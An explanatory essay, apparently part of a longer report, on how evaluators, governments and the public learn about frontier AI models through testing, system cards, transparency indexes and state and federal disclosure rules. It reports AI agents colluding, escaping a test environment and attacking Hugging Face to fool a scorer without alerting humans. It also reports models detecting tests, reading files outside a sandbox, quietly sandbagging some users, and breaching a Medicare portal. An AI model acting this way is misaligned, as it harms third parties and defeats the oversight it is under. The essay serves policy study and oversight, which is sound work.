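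METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It relied on OpenAI's scores even though it had good access by current standards, including to the model's raw reasoning and a version with fewer safeguards. OpenAI also had the right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR says that it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

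Some tests have become too easy. GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview both scored at least 95 per cent on CAISI's three school mathematics competitions, and GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher on one of them. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, Mythos Preview scored 80 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 42. An official who had seen only the mathematics scores would have thought the two models equally capable. Test makers keep replacing saturated benchmarks, and Kapoor and colleagues list five popular ones that had successors within two years. But a tester who gets a new model for a week has to use tests that already exist.

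Some models can detect a test, as Bengio and colleagues warn, and this problem is harder because even a new and difficult test may not measure how such a model behaves in ordinary use. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, another third-party evaluator, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned in 16 per cent of samples that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend). The figure for a version of GPT-5.5 was 43 per cent. The newer model may notice tests less often, or it may notice them without writing it down, and testers cannot tell which from its reasoning text. It would be useful to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real work at the lab, but the lab holds the logs of that work.

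### METR's six days at OpenAI

In August 2026 outsiders got to read such logs, but only because AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills had escaped their test environment the month before and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done.

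METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes unusually deep access. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including their raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

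From this material METR learned things that no test of a finished model would have shown. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their reasoning suggested that the attack was mainly meant to reveal how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and only secondarily to steal answers. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task. METR found no agent that tried to alert a human.

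METR could also check whether it had most of the evidence, which outsiders can rarely do. On its first two visits it worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. It searched them for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack, but found only three. OpenAI repeated this check on a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity, and invited the team back to study a much fuller set. This time METR traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them and six more to a particular agent. If OpenAI had not invited METR back after the second visit, METR would have had to publish with most of the evidence missing.

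METR had to take other things on trust. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model. OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident, so METR could not test how it would behave in slightly different circumstances. METR could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no sign of redaction. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because of resets, and an unknown fraction seemed to end early.

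OpenAI also chose the dates and agreed to seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report, and it limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the raw reasoning. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes that they did. On the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI released a 37-page report of its own. METR had not seen that report and did not check it.

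Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. It made mistakes that the team took some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR found no case of the model lying but was not confident that it would have caught one.

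Commenters on the forum LessWrong, where the report appeared as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected to these terms. One argued that no other industry would call such an investigation independent, and wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an accident. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the team back for more data. METR admits that it worried about discouraging labs from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings. Its account of what the agents did in those days is well supported, because METR could test how complete the records were. The report provides much less evidence about whether OpenAI has fixed the problem, which was outside the agreed questions.

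### Models that anyone can download

Testers don't have to negotiate these terms when a developer publishes a model's weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's evaluation is dated 8 July. CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own cloud servers. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. It could make as many attempts as it could pay for, and it didn't need Z.ai's permission to publish the results.

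Those results were worse than the ones Z.ai reported. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which Z.ai could not have trained for because CAISI keeps it private. CAISI still thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at its release, about level overall with GPT-5.2 from December 2025. It had reached a similar verdict on another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was about eight months behind the American leaders, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that DeepSeek V4 Pro also did worse in private tests than its developer's report suggested.

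Outside testers can measure a model more easily when they have its weights, as tests of a third Chinese model show. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July, a few days before the weights were due, and could run only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability relied on one benchmark with 41 tasks, so it was less certain than their estimates for other models. Kimi K3 completed the simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anything from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

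Having a model's weights does not guarantee a thorough test. CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, although it warned that users can remove them. Its scores for the model are therefore lower bounds too, but CAISI's choice of method caused this, not the developer.

Officials also learn little about the frontier from open weights. The best open models are months behind, so abilities like those of Mythos Preview tend to appear first in models that outsiders cannot download. The weights also don't come with the developer's training records or the logs of its internal use. Officials need the labs' help even to compare open models with the frontier. To measure how far GLM-5.2 trailed the best American models, CAISI had to test those models with their filters off, and only their makers could provide such versions.

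## What labs disclose and what they withhold

Most officials and nearly all funders never get the special model versions that CAISI used. They learn about a new model mainly from the documents its developer publishes, and the developer decides what those documents include.

### Two recent system cards

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, runs to more than 200 pages. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted customers get direct access to Mythos. Anthropic reports tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computers, mislead its users or speed up AI research. About 40 pages cover general ability, and more than 20 cover the model's welfare.

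The account of training takes up less than a page. Anthropic describes the data as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets and text from other models, but doesn't name any dataset. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* lists the size, architecture, training data and training methods of the earlier Claude Mythos 5 as undisclosed. Anthropic itself ran most of the tests in the September card, with contributions from outsiders such as METR.

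OpenAI begins its system card for GPT-6 Astra with the most serious finding, which is that it rates Astra "Critical" for hacking, the first of its models to reach that level. Before the release, OpenAI had explained that a model qualifies if it can either find unknown flaws and build working attacks on many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Officials can act on this warning, but neither condition includes a number, so OpenAI decides how many systems count as "many" and how well defended they must be.

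### Safety frameworks and risk reports

In their safety frameworks, AI labs describe which abilities they would treat as dangerous and what they would do about them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a level called Critical. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind has a similar document.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of these documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54. The standard is harsh for a young industry, and a company may be more careful in practice than its framework requires. But outsiders can see only the framework, and when it uses phrases like "may consider"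 and "as appropriate", they cannot predict what the lab will do or show afterwards that it broke a promise.

Outsiders also cannot tell how close a model came to a threshold. In one biology exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, a newer Anthropic model, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without it. No team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the company's second biological threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside Anthropic knew what result would have changed it.

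Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which argue that its systems are safe enough. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in the February 2026 report and judged that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. Some of that evidence came from a staff survey, which METR thought revealed little about overall risk because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR also noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, some of which METR had seen only through other work with Anthropic.

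### The transparency index

The best-known attempt to measure disclosure across companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford and elsewhere have produced since 2023. They write 100 indicators, such as whether a company reveals its main data sources, the computing power it used or how people use its product. They then collect each company's disclosures, award points and let the company respond. The average score was 37 in 2023 and rose to 58 in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that it had fallen to 40.

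Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. Wan and colleagues revised the indicators and added companies that disclose very little, including xAI, which scored 14. Companies had also raised the 2024 average by filling in reports for the researchers, publishing new information on 16.6 indicators on average. In 2025, six of the 13 companies submitted no report, so the researchers had to search for the information themselves.

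But most companies that appear in both years lost points. Mistral lost 37, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. Changes to the indicators may explain the small losses, but probably not the large ones. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models and how that use affects the economy. Stanford HAI found that 80 of 95 notable models in 2025 were released without training code, which is consistent with this, although the index covers far more than code.

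Lynch attributes to the index the observation that the most capable models often disclose the least. The company scores fit this only loosely. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all finished in the middle, well above xAI and Midjourney and far below IBM, which scored 95. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one. (Klyman joined Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores.)

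### The economics of staying silent

Economists have a well-known argument that companies will voluntarily disclose nearly everything. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. Suppose every lab has a safety score between 0 and 1, with 1 the safest and all scores equally likely. Outsiders know every lab has a score, and they can check any score a lab publishes. If they assume a silent lab is average, at 0.5, every lab above 0.5 will publish. The labs still silent now average 0.25, so those above 0.25 publish as well. This continues until only the very worst labs, which have nothing to gain from publishing, stay silent.

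The argument breaks down when a lab might be silent because it never ran the test. Ronald Dye showed this in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), a paper about companies and investors. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a lab has a score, and let t be the score at which publishing and staying silent are equally attractive. Half of all labs have no score and are worth 0.5 on average. Another 0.5 × t of them have a score below t and hide it, and these are worth t/2 on average. Outsiders can't distinguish the two groups, so they value any silent lab at the average of both:

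t = (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5t × t/2) / (0.5 + 0.5t)

This simplifies to t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so t is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Labs that score below 0.41 stay silent, and outsiders can't tell them from labs that never ran the test. Outsiders therefore value every silent lab at 0.41. That is too high for labs hiding a score, which average 0.21, and too low for labs with no score, which would otherwise be valued at 0.5.

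The same calculation for other probabilities shows what happens as outsiders become surer that a lab ran the test:

| Chance that a lab has a score | Labs stay silent below | Share of labs that are silent | Share of silent labs hiding a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Dye's model fits AI only in part, because it assumes that outsiders can check whatever a lab publishes, and in AI they often can't. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so a high score might partly reflect memorized answers. A lab with a poor result can therefore publish a flattering number, an option that Dye left out.

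Dye also assumes that chance determines whether a lab has a score, but labs choose which tests to run. A lab that expects a bad result can skip the test, a danger Mulani and Whittlestone pointed out, so a missing score is even harder to interpret.

Publishing costs nothing in Dye's model, but a lab that publishes may give away secrets. Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model includes such a cost. If publishing costs a lab 0.1 on the same scale, labs scoring below 0.2 stay silent even when everyone knows they have a score. (The threshold t is where the value of publishing, t − 0.1, equals the value of silence, t/2.) It is also unclear what counts as a bad score. A company may be glad to advertise that its model is excellent at finding software flaws, while a security official reads the same result as a warning.

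Labs publish more bad news than the model predicts. In the September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It also reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and possibly harder to monitor, and that an outside tester had seen it exploit a flaw to read files outside its test environment. In November, Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's released models and published the results.

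Labs may keep disclosing results partly because they have done so before. When a company publishes the same chapters with every model, readers know it has the results and would notice if one disappeared. Staff and reputation probably matter too, since labs recruit people who care about safety. Disclosure can also have consequences. In June 2026 Anthropic stated in a 319-page card that Fable 5 would quietly give less effective help with building frontier models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to the passage. Within two days of the release, Anthropic had revised it and said the earlier text described the "initial version" of the safeguard.

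A lab's disclosures do not show what it leaves out. Mowshowitz, reviewing Anthropic's August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was pleasantly surprised by how much alarming information the company had volunteered, but only on the presumption that it had not omitted the worst.

### Choosing which results to publish

Labs can also mislead people with accurate numbers. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors see anonymous answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. Its rankings were a standard way to compare models when Singh, Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion* in 2025. They found that a few companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the score they liked. Meta had tested 27 versions in the run-up to Llama 4.

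If all 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the top score would still be expected to be about two standard deviations above their true level. In practice the versions differ, so picking the best is partly ordinary product development. The public can correct for the selection only if it knows how many versions a company tried. Meta's case was worse because the score it advertised belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. That version ranked second, while the downloadable version later ranked 32nd. LMArena, which runs the site, disputed the paper's findings and said any developer could submit more models. Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

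OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark that Epoch AI built from difficult, unpublished mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 per cent of the problems, when earlier models had managed about 2 per cent. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only after this announcement, in a revised version of its paper, and few people noticed until January 2025. Its contract with OpenAI had stopped it from revealing the funding earlier, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it. Epoch AI admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to be open, and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

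When Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025, it got about 10 per cent. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the company had allowed its model more computing power, and Epoch tested a different version on a different set of problems. But an official who read the December announcement had no way to learn about these differences or who had paid for the exam.

### Models that only the lab uses

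Labs sometimes release a model before its system card. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card (Google's term for a system card), despite promising such disclosures at a summit in Seoul. Google said on 2 April that the card was "forthcoming" but still had not published it a week later.

A lab may publish no model card for a model it uses only internally. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment, so tests timed to a release come too late for some risks. Before release, a thief could steal the model, and staff may already be using it to write the lab's code.

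METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with unusual access: it could interview staff and see data about training runs and computing power, as well as the scores of unreleased systems. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had finished training three of these systems, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October. Mowshowitz identifies Mythos 5.2, which reached customers in November, as a variant of Model 3. Model 4 was still internal.

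Scores from unreleased models changed estimates of how fast AI was improving. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz explains that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. The internal scores make that argument hard to maintain. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval, 1.5 to 2.8). A system card without the newest models had put the figure at 1.7.

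METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI helping with the research. Readers have to take much of this on trust because, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported, Anthropic could redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended withholding what was driving the acceleration. He said the information was commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

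The second reason, safety, is serious and applies elsewhere. Publishing the exact prompts that defeat a biology filter would help people defeat it, and a detailed description of how a lab protects its model weights would help someone steal them. But in this case the same redactions can be justified on either safety or commercial grounds, so an outsider can't tell which reason decided them. In October, before METR's report came out, Anthropic accepted narrower redaction rights in a separate arrangement with METR. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, and METR can publicly question any redaction.

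Anthropic's stock market listing led to a further disclosure. In the Mythos 5.2 card, the company estimated that its research progress had accelerated 1.88 times, with an interval of 1.62 to 2.28. It judged that the model had not doubled its rate of progress, the threshold in its policy. Mowshowitz objected that 32 of Anthropic's 100 recalculations gave a figure of two or more. The day after the release, Anthropic updated its S-1, the prospectus that American companies file before selling shares, to state that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic may have been plainer in the prospectus because investors can sue if it is misleading.

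### Incidents that became public months later

Outsiders also depend on labs to tell them when something has gone wrong. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. In one June case, an agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government learned of it only in September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

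Some delay is reasonable, because a company first has to notice an incident and work out what happened, but three months is a long time for the owner of a breached system, who may need to fix the vulnerability and check what else got in. Officials also can't calculate an incident rate from a list of 19 cases. They don't know how many incidents OpenAI found and left out, how many it missed, or whether labs that publish fewer cases have safer agents or less thorough monitoring. If officials punish the company that discloses the most incidents, other companies will learn to disclose fewer.

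### What California and New York require

Two American states require part of this disclosure by law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe the kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

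The law also requires large developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The office receives these reports confidentially, so the public will see only anonymised annual summaries.

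In terms of Dye's model, SB 53 makes it harder for a lab to pass off a hidden result as a test it never ran. But it does not specify which tests to run, so a lab can still choose the easy ones. Its definition of an incident is also narrow. Most categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, and the Medicare breach probably falls outside them. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size. Stelling and colleagues also point out that it is still unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. If the framework promises only to "consider" a pause, a court will have little to enforce.

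New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 and is due to take effect in January 2027. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) described it as effectively California's law adopted by a second state, because last-minute changes had made the two similar. The act requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The EU has gone further by giving its AI Office the power to demand information from labs.

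Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports laws like these as a first step because they should produce the evidence legislators need to write stricter rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objects that Amodei also expects very powerful AI within a year or two, which leaves little time for a second step. If that forecast is right, the objection is a good argument for moving faster, but legislators who skipped disclosure would have to write the stricter rules with the evidence they have now.

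### Staff as a source, and the OpenAI dismissals

Some information leaves labs through employees, who explain results to evaluators, warn officials, post online and talk to journalists. Their accounts can be vivid but unreliable. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated the answers as very weak evidence about the company's overall speed. Still, employees can tell outsiders which questions to ask, which outsiders can't learn from published documents.

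Companies have several ways to discourage employees from speaking out. In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing staff they could lose their vested shares if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the story. California's SB 53 now protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to managers who can deal with it. The law does not extend this protection to third-party evaluators or journalists. A proposed federal law would protect more people.

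On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers rejected this account and accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. According to Korbak, the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job.

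Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can have a duty to talk to an evaluator and still share something the company had forbidden, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. To decide between the accounts, an outsider would need the messages, the rules as staff understood them, and examples of how OpenAI had treated similar cases, but OpenAI holds most of this evidence.

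The dismissals may make other employees more cautious, whichever account is right. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the case had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. Employees who aren't sure what they may tell evaluators will probably tell them less than the rules allow. The formal channel stayed open, and on 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses.

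## How the US government tests models and what it publishes

Five companies have agreed to let CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, test models before release. Its staff can therefore learn about a new model without waiting for a system card or for an employee to talk. This gives the government some facts of its own about frontier AI, but it has published few of them since June 2026.

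### What the labs agreed to

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute. CAISI later renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026.

The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release and do research with the labs. Labs often provide versions with reduced safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and some testing can happen in classified settings. Classified testing matters most for questions about weapons, because the people grading a model's answers may need secret information to know which are correct. In return, the labs get feedback they can use to improve their products.

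By 5 May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models, so testing has become routine. But the count is weak evidence of its quality, because it combines work done before and after release and doesn't cover how long the testers had or whether any lab changed a model because of their findings.

CAISI can't make a lab hand over a model, extend a test or delay a release to fix a flaw. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the labs has a legal duty to listen to it. The article also notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by Britain's AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer, or its findings may have been kept private.

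### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, after the alarm over Mythos Preview, President Trump signed an order that created a second testing process and put security agencies in charge of it. The order, as published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design the process. The NSA handles electronic spying and defends military networks, while CISA defends civilian ones.

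They had to develop classified benchmarks for hacking ability and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify. A developer can ask for a decision while still building the model. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. These partners get the model early so they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

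The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may come long before any public release. If the order had applied in the spring and Anthropic had chosen to take part, government officials could have had access to Mythos Preview from about 8 March, less than two weeks after Anthropic's own staff got it. Some industry officials had wanted a limit of 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

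The benchmarks in the order cover only hacking. A model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at breaking into computers would not cross the threshold, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. The order also reduced CAISI's standing. In May the Commerce Department had described CAISI as the industry's main government contact for testing, but the order only requires the agencies in charge to consult Commerce. BGR says the May draft did not require even that.

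The NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside can catch a mistake. It also points out that there are no public criteria for trusted partners, so a company the government turns down can't tell whether the refusal was fair.

It makes sense to keep the questions and exact threshold in such a process secret, because models could otherwise learn the answers and developers could aim just below the threshold. But these reasons don't apply to the general rules, such as who reviews a model, what happens to it during the review and how a company becomes a trusted partner.

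### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their August deadline. The White House presented it to leading AI companies on 4 August but did not publish it. The order classifies the benchmarks but not the framework, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted, and people who follow AI policy had expected to see the details.

Some details of the framework leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. The last two conditions have no clear definition, according to a person familiar with the briefing cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). Companies are supposed to submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch. That should prevent the confusion between versions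 that affected the British tests of Mythos Preview, but it leaves less time to change the model if the testers find a problem.

The government would also hold submitted models in high-security environments, log access in detail and limit how the company's employees use them. If that is accurate, the review would restrict internal deployment for up to a month, whereas California's law only requires large developers to report on the risks of internal deployment.

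Smaller companies complain that the largest ones saw the rules privately. Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies attended the meeting on the framework. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the preview largely left out open-source developers. A coalition of groups from left and right wants the text published. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out before the meeting that a company that missed it would have to decide whether to volunteer without knowing the terms.

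Developers of open-weight models also fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models. But a company outside the framework avoids a month's wait, which could help it catch up. The size of either effect depends on whether buyers know which models have been reviewed. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Companies can still advertise their participation. In early September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had submitted Astra, and he called the process "productive".

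Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. The government released 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) could learn little from them except the names of two officials involved.

Semafor's *View* defends the secrecy on the grounds that there isn't much to hide yet. It argues that the reviews can't certify a model as safe, because most knowledge of AI safety is in the private sector. They can, it says, give the government a head start on abilities that matter for attack and defence, which the government would want to keep private anyway. This is a reasonable case for withholding some of the findings, but a less convincing one for withholding the rules. The column also accepts that officials running a secret review still rely on what the labs know.

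### CAISI's year

CAISI lost influence during 2026. In April the White House removed CAISI's director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Some officials thought the dispute explained the dismissal, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. Chris Fall replaced him. In May, White House officials told CAISI to take down its announcement of the three new agreements while they finished the executive order.

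About a week after Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order. The centre kept testing models and working with other agencies. Some people in the administration were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

OpenAI was among the companies that spoke up for CAISI, and it asked for the centre to get more money and responsibility. A lab's praise for its own tester is weak evidence of the tester's quality. CAISI's staff are capable, but OpenAI also had reason to prefer a civilian body with no power over it to security officials who might delay a release.

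Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House on 30 June to let CAISI publish again. In his letter (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026), he argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had warned businesses about security flaws in the Chinese company's models. Budd wrote that he was responding to "reports" of the halt, so he seems to have learned of the change in government policy from the press.

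The halt had exceptions. CAISI's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, and the results of the Kimi K3 test it ran jointly with AISI also became public. Both evaluate foreign models, although the first includes scores for American ones. These exceptions fit Budd's request, and they are also politically convenient, since both reports place the Chinese model behind the leading American models.

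Officials who receive CAISI's unpublished results can compare them with what a lab says about its model. Foundations deciding which safety research to pay for can't do this, and neither can most legislators or the companies buying the product. They have to rely on system cards and whichever outside evaluators the labs let in. Government testing can therefore make officials less dependent on the labs without reducing anyone else's dependence. This is particularly awkward for legislators, who also have to judge whether the government's testing is any good. Some can get classified briefings but can't repeat what they hear in a public debate.

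In September Trump began calling AI "super intelligence". In early October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. CAISI became CAISSI that autumn. Its director, Fall, had resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent agency, NIST, was standing in.

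Two former government officials said in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that by November the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worry that political staff could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

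Neither side has much evidence yet. The Associated Press did not report that anyone had changed a finding, but CAISI publishes so little that outsiders would have trouble noticing if someone did. Regular publication would be a better safeguard than a rule about whom CAISI reports to. The events of June give some support to the hope that being closer to the president would bring CAISI more influence, because CAISI had the expertise but people nearer the president made the decision.

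### The decision to block Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. Anthropic says the US government and AISI helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and nobody had objected.

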